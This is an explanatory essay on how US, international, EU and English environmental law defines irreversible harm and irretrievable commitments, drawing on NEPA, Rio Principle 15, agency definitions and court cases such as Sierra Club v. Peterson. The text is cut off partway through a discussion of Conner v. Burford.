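# How environmental and planning law defines irreversible harm and irretrievable commitments

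## What the legal terms mean and where they come from

Environmental and planning laws in many countries attach special duties to acts that nobody can undo. Much of the vocabulary comes from two texts. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to disclose the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources that a project would involve. Internationally, the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, calls for precaution against "serious or irreversible damage". Anyone applying either phrase needs to distinguish the commitments covered by NEPA from the damage covered by the Rio Declaration.

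Suppose a federal agency sells an oil and gas lease in a national forest that has no roads. The sale itself does not change the forest, but it raises two questions. The first is whether the harm would last if someone drilled. An access road might grow over in some decades, but the oil would not come back on any timescale that matters to people. The second is whether the agency can still refuse to allow drilling. If the lease gives the buyer a right to drill somewhere on the tract, the agency has already made the main decision and can control only how the drilling is done. If the agency kept the legal power to forbid drilling altogether, which lawyers call authority to preclude, the sale settled much less.

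Irreversible harm is a state of the world, and commitment is a state of the decision-maker's options. Either can occur without the other. The Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA* (1972), a chapter from the annual report of the White House body that NEPA created, describes two episodes in the Santa Barbara Channel, off California. Early in 1969, wells operating under Interior Department leases blew out after the government had given assurances that precautions were in place, causing an oil spill that nobody had decided on. In 1971 the Secretary of the Interior refused, on environmental grounds, to authorize two proposed platforms in the channel, on leases that the government had already sold. The government could evidently still refuse after selling the leases, or at least the Secretary thought so.

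The distinction matters mostly because a commitment can come before any harm. An official who looks only for harm can truthfully report none at every step until drilling starts, by which time refusing may mean breaking a contract. Looking only for commitments would miss accidents and flag many harmless commitments, such as a ten-year lease on office space.

### The NEPA clause

Section 102(2)(C) of NEPA lists what an agency has to write about before it takes a major action that significantly affects the environment. In the version that Congress passed in 1969, the last of the five items was "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve "should it be implemented"; a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* keeps the old wording. The second item on the same list is adverse environmental effects that the agency cannot avoid. Harm and commitment therefore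 have separate lines, and an agency that has described the damage has not thereby dealt with clause (v). (Agencies have since given the two adjectives separate meanings: roughly, an irreversible commitment ends future options for a resource, and an irretrievable one gives up its use for as long as the decision stands.)

The phrase originally came with a much stronger duty. The bill that Senator Henry Jackson's committee sent to the Senate floor in July 1969 required the responsible official to find that any such commitments "are warranted" (Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, 1969). In its one sentence of explanation, the committee said the finding was needed for significant commitments that are "irreversible and irretrievable under conditions of known technology and reasonable economics". This test depends on know-how and cost, not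 on whether restoration is physically possible. A resource that could be restored only at unreasonable expense counts as lost, though a change in technology can change that classification.

*Reconsidering NEPA* (Daniels, Follett and Salzman, 2021) uses interviews and unpublished papers to reconstruct how the finding was dropped before the year ended. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on air and water pollution, thought Jackson's draft would protect the agencies it was supposed to discipline, because an official would simply declare the damage warranted and anyone who objected would have to overturn an official finding. Jackson's own staff expected these findings to run about two pages. Muskie's side replaced "finding" with "a detailed statement" and insisted on a new item about alternatives, which moved the commitments clause from fourth place to fifth. Tom Jorling, a committee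 lawyer who worked on the change, later explained that it let litigants challenge any agency whose statement was less than detailed.

Muskie's side thought that requiring officials to describe an irreversible commitment, rather than justify it, strengthened the law, though the change appears to weaken it on paper. The litigation record supports their view, at least on enforceability. According to *Reconsidering NEPA*, NEPA has produced more litigation than all other US environmental laws combined. The drawback is that courts have treated the duty as purely procedural, so clause (v) never requires an official to conclude that an irreversible commitment is worth making.

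Congress had never significantly amended the Act when Daniels and colleagues wrote, but it did so two years later in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, the law that dealt with that year's debt ceiling. Clause (v) now covers "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources", according to the compiled text in the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025). According to a lawyers' briefing co-written by Spies, the added word "Federal" means that agencies must now identify only the Federal resources that an action commits, rather than all resources. *Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes Significant Amendments to National Environmental Policy Act*, from another law firm, Parsons Behle, notes the same change.

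Here is what that would mean in practice. Say the Army Corps of Engineers is considering a permit to fill a privately owned wetland. Under the old wording the wetland is a resource that the permit commits, and it belongs in the statement under clause (v). Under the new wording it seems to drop out, because the government doesn't own it. The damage to the wetland still has to appear, under the items on environmental effects. What seems to go missing is the separate duty to point out that a choice about somebody else's resource is closing for good. How far this goes depends on what counts as a Federal resource, and that is not obvious at the edges. (Are the migratory birds on the private marsh Federal?)

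Even official summaries often omit the word "Federal" from clause (v). The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) paraphrases the clause without it, as does a July hearing memo by the staff of the House Committee on Natural Resources (2025). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025), a marked-up copy of the next reform bill, shows the clause with "Federal" still in place. The statute's exact wording also matters more now because the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), a final rule of January 2026, completed the repeal of the government-wide regulations that had governed how agencies applied the statute.

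### What an environmental impact statement is

The "detailed statement" is now called an environmental impact statement, or EIS. The Council on Environmental Quality describes it as the most detailed form of environmental review for a proposed federal action. The agency describes the action's foreseeable effects, compares a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing), and lists the commitments that clause (v) covers. An agency must prepare an EIS when it can reasonably foresee a significant effect on the environment. If it foresees no significant effect, or cannot tell whether there will be one, it normally writes a shorter environmental assessment, unless the action falls into a category that agencies have excluded from review. An EIS must list irreversible commitments, but irreversibility alone does not require an agency to prepare one, so a permanent commitment with small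 effects may never get an EIS.

One federal agency, the lead agency, is responsible for the EIS. Under the current statute, a project's sponsor, such as a company, may draft the EIS under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. The agency invites public comment when it announces the EIS, consults other federal agencies with relevant jurisdiction or expertise, and makes the result public. It has two years to finish the EIS, which is limited to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of extraordinary complexity, excluding citations and appendices. Final EISs that followed drafts from 2013 to 2017 averaged 669 pages, and agencies took more than four and a half years on average to complete the process.

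As for who can sue, NEPA has no general clause that lets citizens go to court. They go anyway, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies, and they have to show that the decision injures them in some concrete way. Environmental groups do this on behalf of their members. (NEPA itself does spell out one right to go to court. It belongs to project sponsors, who may petition a judge when an agency misses its deadline.)

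The courts took up the role quickly. In the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case, on nuclear plant licensing, a federal appeals court in Washington said its duty was to ensure that lawmakers' intentions were not lost "in the vast hallways of the federal bureaucracy". The Congressional Record (1971) reprints the opinion. A plaintiff who wins such a case typically gets some delay and a better statement, but the agency may make the same decision again after considering it.

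More than 180 jurisdictions have adopted similar laws modeled on NEPA. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration also calls for impact assessment. Its threshold is also a "significant adverse impact", and it does not mention reversibility.

### Rio Principle 15 and its forerunner

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states are to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they are not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

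This wording removes an excuse for inaction but does not prescribe any particular measure. A government that declines to act because the measure costs too much, or because it lacks the means, has not obviously violated it. Because the wording uses "or", it covers damage that is serious but repairable. Taken literally, it also covers damage that is permanent but trivial, which presumably nobody intended.

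The phrase "serious or irreversible damage" appeared twenty years before the Rio Declaration, in Principle 6 of the United Nations' *Stockholm Declaration* (1972). It requires that discharges of toxic substances and heat "must be halted" when they exceed what the environment can render harmless, so that they do not inflict such damage on ecosystems. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, a legal commentary on both declarations, points out that the precaution rule in Rio's Principle 15 has no counterpart in the Stockholm text. Principle 15 applies when nobody is sure how much the environment can absorb, whereas Principle 6 orders a stop to discharges when that limit is known.

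Neither declaration is formally binding. Wirth (1995), in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, classes such texts as "soft law", which can later become treaties or custom that binds states. Whether Principle 15 has done so is disputed. Negotiators were already wary of the idea in 1992, when a European attempt to call precaution a "principle" failed. The text says "approach" instead, although lawyers mostly use the term "precautionary principle". The United States has since questioned whether it is a rule of customary law, but Handl reports that a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards customary status in 2011.

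### Four jobs for one idea

Irreversibility has four functions in these texts and the law around them. For example, it triggers disclosure under NEPA, and under Principle 15 it justifies acting before the science is settled.

A party that wants a temporary court order to keep a situation unchanged usually also has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that no later judgment or payment could make good. This is closely related to irreversible harm but not identical. For example, demolishing a warehouse is irreversible, but the harm to its owner is not irreparable because money can compensate for it.

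Sometimes the law forbids harm. The Stockholm principle takes this form but isn't binding. A US transportation law of 1966, which the Council on Environmental Quality counts among NEPA's precursors, contains a binding ban. It bars the Secretary of Transportation from approving a project that encroaches on a public park, wildlife refuge or historic site unless there is no "feasible and prudent alternative". The test doesn't use the word "irreversible", but it combines a prohibition with a stated exception, as a ban on irreversible harm would need to do.

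The legal function of these phrases can't be determined from their wording alone. Within about six months, the requirement for "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" changed from an official finding that they were warranted to an agency describing them, although the phrase stayed the same. "Serious or irreversible damage" was used in an order to stop polluting and later in a rule about scientific doubt.

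The jobs also differ in how precisely the terms must be defined. If an agency wrongly lists something as an irreversible commitment in an EIS, the document contains an unnecessary paragraph. If a body with the power to forbid projects makes the same mistake, it blocks one that would have done no lasting harm, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it allows permanent harm. Congress had proposals for stronger powers of this kind in 1969. Senator Joseph Tydings wanted an environmental council that could delay damaging projects, and a House subcommittee's counsel proposed that the council be able to issue stop orders. Neither idea made it into the Act, so the phrase in clause (v) has never had to serve as grounds for a veto.

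Some proposals for governing a world with advanced AI include a guardian, an authority that would protect a long period of human deliberation and whose only power would be to block irreversible acts. From the first day, its veto would depend on the definition of "irreversible", which would be the main limit on what it could block.

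## Deciding whether a loss is irreversible

In the literal sense, every act is irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives two examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the country permanently loses the use of that oil during those years. Under this definition, a rule against irreversible acts would forbid both the oil project and the delay.

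Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, attributes the difficulty to how people describe an act. If the government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nothing else can happen on that land in May, so the decision is irreversible in that narrow sense. It is reversible if described more broadly as putting a road where there was none, since a later government can remove the road. A usable test therefore has to specify what must be recoverable. Removing a highway can clear the land but can't restore its history of never having had one. That difference doesn't matter to anyone for most roads, but it may be the whole dispute over a forest that people value partly because nobody has ever logged it.

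### What people mean by the word

Most people who call a loss irreversible mean that restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult within a period that matters. Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates such losses from others. People can often return developed land to its original state if they pay enough, and even lost forests can come back, so the practical question is usually the cost. He also suggests that permanence in this sense is mostly an aspect of how serious a loss is. Losing a wisdom tooth or a very small forest with no wildlife may be permanent, but neither loss justifies special precautions.

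Economists call a cost irreversible when nobody can recover it once it is spent, as with an advertising budget. Spending the money also gives up the chance to wait and learn more. Building on this idea, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. The payment is like the price of a financial option, which buys the right to act later without requiring it.

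The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the reasoning in 1974, using a redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cutting. Suppose logging is worth 60, this year or next. The standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the government will learn which next year. Logging now yields 60 and never logging yields 50 on average, so a government that had to make a final decision today would log. If it waits, it can keep the forest in the good case (100) and log in the bad one (60), for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than logging now, and the government should wait if the delay costs less than that. If it could restore the redwoods next year at no cost, waiting would have no advantage.

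The same calculation can favor going ahead. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions means spending capital that nobody can recoup, and it may push countries toward nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks. Sunstein writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", though he still thinks the losses from warming justify the sunk costs of cutting emissions. An authority that could only refuse proposals would have to count what is permanently lost when it refuses, and it can't do that under a definition that covers only the proposed act.

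Sunstein argues that if tigers die out, people lose something unique, which they never valued on the same scale as money. Option value doesn't explain why people care about that loss. His point is that money is a different kind of thing, however large the sum, not that tigers are infinitely valuable. On this view, irreversibility requires only that officials consider the loss in its own terms, and it implies no premium or formula. Sunstein finds that option value best fits climate change and that uniqueness best fits extinction.

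Outsiders may also never learn whether an attempt to repair a loss was enough, as Sunstein (2017) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*. The law blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2018) quotes his related concern about courts that cannot put a money value on a loss and will be no better able to do so afterwards.

An official with a gravel permit on the desk needs something narrower than any of this.

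### US agencies on gravel and juniper

NEPA does not define "irreversible" or "irretrievable", so agencies have supplied definitions. In a draft plan for one of its planning areas, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal public lands, defined an irreversible commitment as a decision about a resource, generally a nonrenewable one, that will "limit the ability for future generations to use that resource". BLM's example is a sand and gravel mine. Once a company has dug up and processed the gravel, no more will form "within a reasonable timeframe".

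An irretrievable commitment, by contrast, is "the loss of production or use of a resource". BLM gives the example of juniper trees spreading into sagebrush. If the agency leaves the juniper alone, the land stops producing forage, and nobody can recover the forage lost in the meantime. BLM reasons that the decision is not irreversible because treating the juniper could still bring the grassland back.

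New York City's *Bronx Special Natural Area District Update EIS* uses nearly the same pair of definitions. It describes irreversibility as "the loss of future options", much as French nuclear-waste law defines reversibility by what later generations can still decide. It also applies the term to things that renew only over long periods, such as soil productivity. Its example of an irretrievable loss is the season's crop lost when farmland is used for a non-agricultural event, after which farming can resume.

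The irretrievable category is very broad. BLM's plan says that forage eaten by livestock is unavailable to wildlife, but that a ban on grazing would also irretrievably commit the forage that the land produced. Either decision gives something up, as in the example of Jones and his tennis match. New York City even counts the human effort of constructing buildings. A rule that requires disclosure of irretrievable commitments can work with a category this broad, although it produces some tedious paragraphs, but a rule that banned them could not.

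The irreversible category is tighter, but "a reasonable timeframe" doesn't specify a length. Another BLM statement, for a historic ranch, treats a decision as irreversible if it destroys or removes a resource, or if useful renewal would take longer than "the useful life of the project" or come only "at exorbitant expense". The part about expense resembles the 1969 Senate committee's "reasonable economics". The part about project life has the strange result that the longer a project lasts, the fewer of its effects count as irreversible. Felling a stand of trees that needs sixty years to grow back would be irreversible if done for a visitor center with a forty-year life, but not for a dam that lasts a century.

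The ranch statement correctly treats neglect as a possible cause of irreversible loss, which a narrower test might overlook. It includes the option of doing nothing, under which the historic buildings would go on decaying, and it classes that decay as irreversible.

The agency that writes the statement makes all these classifications, based on whether a resource could come back. The juniper case shows why this test is weak. If nobody ever pays for the treatment, the forage stays lost just as the gravel does, yet it is still classed as recoverable. The classifications also leave out partial recovery. BLM's plan lists a drop in wildlife diversity as an irretrievable loss, which implies that the species can return, but it doesn't cover a community that regains only half of them. The ranch statement does allow for substitutes, and treats restoring other areas of the ranch as a way to "largely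 offset" the loss of soil and vegetation under the new buildings.

BLM's plan does include cultural losses, and says that a disturbed archaeological or fossil site cannot be replaced. But it describes the harm as the lost chance to collect "meaningful data". By that measure, bulldozing a burial ground would cause little loss if archaeologists had already fully recorded its contents, though the descendants of the people buried there might disagree.

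### California asks what people will do next

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), the state's counterpart to NEPA, has an answer to the juniper problem. Under its guidelines, irreversibility depends on whether anyone is likely to reverse a change, which can differ greatly from whether anyone could. The California Code of Regulations' *Consideration and Discussion of Significant Environmental Impacts* states that using nonrenewable resources may be irreversible because "a large commitment of such resources makes removal or nonuse thereafter unlikely".

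California's guidelines rely on a prediction about how people will behave. Their example is a highway improvement that opens up a previously inaccessible area. Such effects "generally commit future generations to similar uses". A later government could physically remove the road, which is why Sunstein considered a highway reversible. But by then people will have built houses and shops along it and would probably oppose its removal as voters, so the guidelines treat the change as close to irreversible.

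The guidelines also say that accidents can cause irreversible damage, which covers losses that nobody chose. They say agencies should evaluate irretrievable commitments "to assure that such current consumption is justified". This resembles the finding that commitments "are warranted", which Congress dropped from NEPA in 1969, but the guidelines' wording appears in a rule about what a report should discuss.

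The lead agency makes the forecast, which is hard to make or check. Agencies don't often have to make it, because the requirement applies only when a public agency adopts a plan, policy or ordinance, when a local boundary commission makes certain decisions, or when a project also needs a federal environmental impact statement under NEPA. San Diego County's *Cottonwood Sand Mine Project Final Environmental Impact Report* concludes that none of these applies to the mine. So a sand mine in California can go without the analysis, even though digging up sand is BLM's textbook example of an irreversible commitment.

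Agencies that do the analysis sometimes interpret irreversible change broadly. *Significant Irreversible Changes Due to the Proposed Project* (2019), a chapter from a California report on a development scheme, lists lumber, gravel, steel and water among the "nonrenewable and slowly-renewable" materials that construction would consume. By that standard, almost any building makes an irreversible change.

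The California wording works well for identifying lock-in. Apart from accidents, it covers resources that people use and patterns of use that persist. It can easily miss a loss such as a plant dying out on land nobody wanted, because that loss doesn't commit anyone to a future use. The wording also gives no guidance on substitutes, or on a place that people keep using in the same way after it has stopped meaning anything to them.

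### Measuring the time to recover

A test based on a number of years is easier to check than one based on a political forecast. The most definite period comes from FAO's *International Guidelines for the Management of Deep-Sea Fisheries in the High Seas* (2008). FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, wrote them for fisheries whose gear is likely to touch the seafloor, where many species grow slowly and mature late. Under the guidelines, an impact is temporary if it is limited in duration and lets the ecosystem recover "over an acceptable time frame", which should be "in the order of 5-20 years". A loss of species or habitat that lasts longer can count as a significant adverse impact, which states are supposed to prevent.

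The test does not use the word "irreversible". Unlike the American definitions above, it covers repeated disturbances. If the interval between them is shorter than the recovery time, the impact is more than temporary. For example, a patch of seafloor that needs twelve years to recover from trawling would heal within the range after a single pass, but it never fully recovers if trawlers cross it every eight years.

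States and regional fisheries organizations decide, case by case, where in the range to draw the line. FAO tells them to take the precautionary approach to how long an impact will last when they have little information, which will often be the case because the depth makes research expensive. The guidelines are not binding, however. Korseberg (2018), who examines whether they have any law-making effect, describes them as a voluntary instrument.

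FAO's guidelines address substitutes for a lost ecosystem fairly carefully but are weaker on partial recovery. One criterion for a vulnerable ecosystem is that it is unique, or contains rare species, so that similar areas "could not" compensate for its loss. Another provision calls for considering how much of the affected habitat type exists. The guidelines also protect an ecosystem's "structure or function" but don't specify how much of either must recover within twenty years.

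In 2021 a panel of twelve criminal lawyers proposed adding ecocide to the crimes in the statute of the International Criminal Court, which include genocide and war crimes. Their draft, in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), covers unlawful or wanton acts that the perpetrator knows are substantially likely to cause severe damage that is also either widespread or long-term. It sets no number of years for "long-term", defining it as damage that is irreversible or that "cannot be redressed through natural recovery within a reasonable period of time".

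The panel rejected two precedents for setting a fixed period. A disarmament committee had interpreted "long-lasting" in a 1976 treaty against environmental warfare as several months or a season. In the background papers to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, "long-term" meant decades. The panel thought a season was probably too short, decades were possibly too long, and both were somewhat arbitrary. It decided that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances. Prosecutors would not have to wait for that period to end before bringing a case.

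A comment on the ICC Forum objects that "long-term" and the draft's other thresholds lack any "objective boundary", so people could not know in advance what the crime was. The objection is strong against "a reasonable period of time", which gives no figure, whereas a trawler captain can look up FAO's twenty years. But a fixed figure in the draft would have to suit coral, tundra and groundwater alike. FAO could offer its range partly because it was writing about one kind of place and was not setting criminal penalties.

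The words "natural recovery" in the ecocide panel's draft exclude repair by people. A company that has poisoned a river could not argue that the damage is short-term because an unfunded billion-dollar cleanup would fix it. California deals with unfunded restoration differently, by asking whether the restoration is likely. The drawback of the panel's approach is that damage someone will soon repair cheaply may count as long-term, though the draft's separate requirement of severity should screen out most such cases.

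Older readings of "severe" mentioned natural and economic resources "or other assets". The panel replaced "or other assets" with "cultural" resources to make explicit what elements of the environment mean to people, especially indigenous peoples. Because it placed culture under severity, the loss of a sacred grove would make the damage more severe, but whether the damage was long-term would still depend on recovery.

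The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024) turned similar language into law. It requires member states to treat certain environmental crimes as more serious when they cause "widespread and substantial damage which is either irreversible or long-lasting" to air, soil or water, to a habitat in a protected site, or to an ecosystem of considerable size or value. The maximum prison term must be at least eight years for these more serious offenses, and at least three or five years, depending on the offense, for the basic ones when nobody has died. A European Parliament summary describes the more serious offenses as comparable to ecocide. Member states had until 21 May 2026 to bring their own law into line, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1203* (2024).

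The directive's definitions article covers "ecosystem" but not "irreversible" or "long-lasting", which leaves the meaning of those terms to national legislatures and courts. Courts may also count the same fact twice, because reversibility both helps determine whether damage is "substantial" and forms part of the definition of the aggravated crime. The other factors in deciding whether damage is "substantial" include its extent, its duration and the prior condition of the place. The Australian *Telstra* judgment lists comparable factors for applying the precautionary principle. The directive's factors do let a court grade the damage, so it can at least take into account that a marsh has half recovered.

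The directive's penalties are more precise than its definition. A state may order the offender to restore the environment if the damage is reversible. If the damage is irreversible, or the offender is unable to restore the environment, the state may order compensation. The remedy is therefore the same whether repair is impossible or only beyond the offender's ability.

### England's list of things nobody can replace

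Tests of recovery time mostly measure how long something of the same kind will take to return, but for a few kinds of habitat, English planning law considers whether anything else could replace what is there. The official guidance, *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain*, describes these habitats as impossible to create, or as needing "a very long time" to regain their "normal ecological function" once damaged, because of their age, uniqueness, species diversity or rarity. "Biodiversity net gain" is the rule that a development must increase the value of habitats by at least 10 percent, as measured by an official scoring system.

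That is the idea behind the category, but it isn't the legal test. Under *The Biodiversity Gain Requirements (Irreplaceable Habitat) Regulations 2024* (2024), a habitat is irreplaceable if it is on a list. The list has eight entries:

- blanket bog
- lowland fens
- limestone pavements (the habitat at stake in the EU's *Sweetman* judgment)
- coastal sand dunes
- ancient woodland
- ancient and veteran trees
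- Spartina saltmarsh swards
- Mediterranean saltmarsh scrub

Defra's *Irreplaceable habitats and BNG* (2023), a post from the government's environment department, explains that the list was chosen because it was already in use and would give developers and local authorities some certainty while they got used to the new rules. A list has the advantage that nobody has to estimate a recovery time or predict what a later council will do. A surveyor identifies the habitat, if necessary with guidance from Natural England, the government's nature adviser, and the list determines whether it counts as irreplaceable.

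A list is hard to keep up to date. Defra promised a public consultation on the definition and the list for the second half of 2024. The Rivers Trust's *National Planning Policy Framework consultation* (2026), a response from March, still asked for the "long-awaited and promised full list" and argued for including chalk streams. In August the government published a new version of the *National Planning Policy Framework*, its statement of planning policy for England. *Revised National Planning Policy Framework published* (2026), from CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, reports that the new definition still leaves out chalk streams, upland hay meadows and floodplain meadows. A chalk stream may well be as hard to recreate as a fen, so its absence from the list doesn't show that its loss would be reversible.

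Some entries on the list of irreplaceable habitats seem odd if the test is how long a habitat takes to restore. The schedule to *The Biodiversity Gain Requirements (Irreplaceable Habitat) Regulations 2024* says that Spartina, a cord-grass, colonizes "a wide range of substrates", from soft mud to shingle, so it seems unlikely to take centuries to return. The schedule defines ancient woodland as land continuously wooded since at least 1600 and includes plantations on such land, so a stand of young conifers can qualify. A dead veteran tree also counts because it remains valuable to wildlife for many decades.

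The August framework says that proposals for development that would destroy or degrade these habitats "should be refused". The guidance on net gain is slightly less absolute, allowing permission only in "exceptional circumstances". The local planning authority decides, or, for nationally significant infrastructure, the decision-maker for that regime. The scoring tool excludes losses of irreplaceable habitat from its calculation, substitutes don't count toward the score, and developers cannot buy official credits to cover the losses. Developers must instead agree a special compensation strategy with the authority. Although the guidance says that replacing the habitat "would be impossible", compensation can still leave people better off than they would be without it.

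The list protects habitat, so two woods of the same age and type get the same protection, even if a village has buried its dogs in one of them for two hundred years. The planning framework covers the historic environment in a separate chapter, with its own policies.

### Six losses compared

The table below applies all the yardsticks to the same things, which shows most clearly where they differ. Three of the recovery times are round numbers assumed for illustration: ten years for a scraped seagrass meadow, fifty for a timber plantation, and a thousand for a meter of peat that builds up by a millimeter a year. The others have sources. England defines ancient woodland as woodland that has existed since at least 1600, so a wood planted today could not match it for more than four centuries, and BLM's ranch statement puts recovery of old-growth forest at "hundreds of years". FAO's range was written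 for the deep sea and the English list covers only England, but the table applies both to places outside their scope. The ecocide column covers only the "long-term" part of the draft.

| Loss | Time to recover | BLM definitions | California wording | FAO range | Ecocide draft: long-term? | English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagrass meadow, scraped once | 10 years (assumption) | Irretrievable | No | Temporary | Probably not | Not listed |
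| Plantation timber, felled and replanted | 50 years (assumption) | Probably irretrievable | Probably not | More than temporary | Arguable | Listed only if the site is ancient woodland |
| Ancient woodland, cleared for a road | Over 400 years | Irreversible | Yes | More than temporary | Yes | Listed |
| A meter of peat, stripped from a blanket bog | 1,000 years (assumption) | Irreversible | Yes | More than temporary | Yes | Listed |
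| Gravel, dug from a pit | Not within "a reasonable timeframe" | Irreversible | Yes, where the duty applies | No answer | Yes, but hardly severe | Not listed |
| Burial ground, bulldozed | Never | Irreversible | Probably | No answer | Yes, and possibly severe | Not listed |

The tests agree only on the woodland and the peat. They disagree on the plantation because fifty years is a long time in fisheries but normal in forestry. In England, the answer for the plantation depends on what was on the site before the conifers were planted.

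Some entries would change even if the biology stayed the same. If a developer builds a marina over the seagrass, the California entry becomes "yes", since nobody is likely to remove a marina. If a dredger comes back every eight years, the FAO entry becomes "more than temporary". Even the BLM entries can change. Under the ranch statement's definition, the plantation becomes an irreversible loss if the project that replaces it will last only thirty years.

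The rows for the gravel and the burial ground are almost identical. A test of permanence cannot distinguish the two losses because neither will come back, although most people would accept a gravel pit and many would fight for the graves. Sunstein's idea of a unique loss captures this difference. Of these legal tests, the ecocide draft comes closest to using that idea. Under the draft, harm to cultural resources can count toward severity, but judges must decide how much weight to give it.

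## Finding the moment at which a decision becomes a commitment

A decision-maker can commit to a harmful activity years before any harm occurs. American courts use the term "point of commitment" for the moment after which the decision-maker can no longer refuse the activity. NEPA requires an agency to prepare its EIS while it can still refuse, but the statute doesn't specify when that stage ends, so courts look for the point of commitment.

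An agency that writes the EIS very early has little to put in it, because nobody knows yet where the roads and wells will go. If it waits until it knows those locations, it may be describing a choice it has already made.

### Breeder reactors, an antitrust case and water options

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, faced this problem in 1973 in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The Commission was developing the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. It was willing to write an environmental impact statement for each test plant but considered commercial use too remote for a statement on the whole program. The court required one anyway. It weighed how likely the technology was to succeed and how soon, how much anyone could say about its effects, how severe those effects would be, and how far the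 program was already making irretrievable commitments and closing off options. Judge Skelly Wright's opinion explained that early commitments matter because once the government has spent money developing a technology, the balance of costs and benefits shifts in favor of using it.

Commitment was one factor among several in that case, but within a few years it became the main test. When the Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against Mobil and other large oil companies, Mobil argued that the Commission had to prepare an EIS. The Second Circuit disagreed. In *Mobil Oil v. FTC* (1977), it held that the duty arises with a "critical agency decision" that irreversibly and irretrievably commits resources to an action affecting the environment. The pending antitrust case had not produced such a decision and might never do so.

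*Environmental Defense Fund v. Andrus* (1979) applied the test to contracts. The Interior Department wanted to sell options on water from federal reservoirs. Granting an option would not itself divert any water, and nobody could be sure how the buyers would use the water. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, still required an environmental impact statement (EIS) before the department granted the options, because afterward the government could not back out on its own.

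Another 1979 appeal to the same court concerned a contract that committed the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, to provide power. According to Leagle, a publisher of court decisions, the trial court had held the contract valid but unenforceable until impact statements had assessed its implications. Such a remedy makes a firm promise conditional after the fact, but it can't recover what the parties spent before the ruling.

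### The Palisades leases

The clearest statement of the rule came in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983). The case concerned the Palisades, a 247,000-acre roadless area in two national forests in Idaho and Wyoming. The Forest Service had marked the area for more study before recommending whether Congress should protect it as wilderness, and the agency had to maintain the area's character until then. In 1980 the agency received applications for oil and gas leases there. It wrote an environmental assessment, concluded that leasing would have no significant impact, and did not prepare an EIS.

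The terms of the leases depended on the land. The assessment classed about 80 percent of the area as highly sensitive, meaning that exploration would "irreversibly" alter some feature of it. Slopes steeper than 40 percent qualified, as did land that threatened wildlife needed. Leases there carried a no-surface-occupancy (NSO) term, which barred the company from using the surface unless the Forest Service later approved it. On the remaining 28,000 acres or so, the company had to submit its plans for approval, but the government could only attach conditions to them. (The acreages don't quite fit together, since a fifth of 247,000 is nearly 50,000. Presumably the agencies didn't lease the whole area.)

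The Forest Service had therefore sorted the land by how irreversible the harm would be and kept the strongest powers where it expected the worst harm. The Sierra Club accepted that the NSO leases were safe to sell. It appealed only over the 28,000 acres that the agency thought less fragile, because there the government had given up the power to refuse.

The government argued that signing a lease does not affect the land. It said that few leases lead to exploration and fewer still to oil, and that a company wanting to drill would have to submit a plan, which the agency would then study. The trial judge accepted this argument, believing that the lease terms let the government block any development. That belief proved wrong on appeal. When the judges asked whether the agency could refuse an access road, the government's lawyer replied that there was "a very fine line between preclusion and strict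 control", and that the agency had kept strict control. The lawyer also said that the government had never claimed it could stop all exploration and development on this land.

The court decided the case on that line, because strict control still left the Interior Department with "an irrevocable commitment to allow some surface disturbing activities". It held that an agency must determine at the outset whether its action *can* have significant effects, and it dismissed as a "prophecy" the argument that most leases would probably never reach the drilling stage.

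The judges took seriously the complaint that nobody can assess a well without knowing where it will be, and they gave the Department a choice. It could write a full EIS before selling the leases, or it could postpone the study if it kept the authority both to forbid all surface activity until a company proposed something specific and to reject that proposal if the consequences were unacceptable. It needed both powers because the first alone would only delay the drilling. The reasoning seems to be that an agency too uncertain to write an EIS is also too uncertain to give up its veto. The three-judge panel was unanimous and included Antonin Scalia, later a conservative justice of the Supreme Court.

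### Seven hundred leases in Montana

The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning on a much larger scale in *Conner v. Burford*, 848 F.2d 1441 (July 1988, replacing a January opinion). BLM had sold more than 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of the Flathead and Gallatin National Forests in Montana, relying on assessments that found the sale itself harmless. NSO terms covered all of the land in only 57 leases, part of it in around 500 more, and none of it in the remaining 150 or so.

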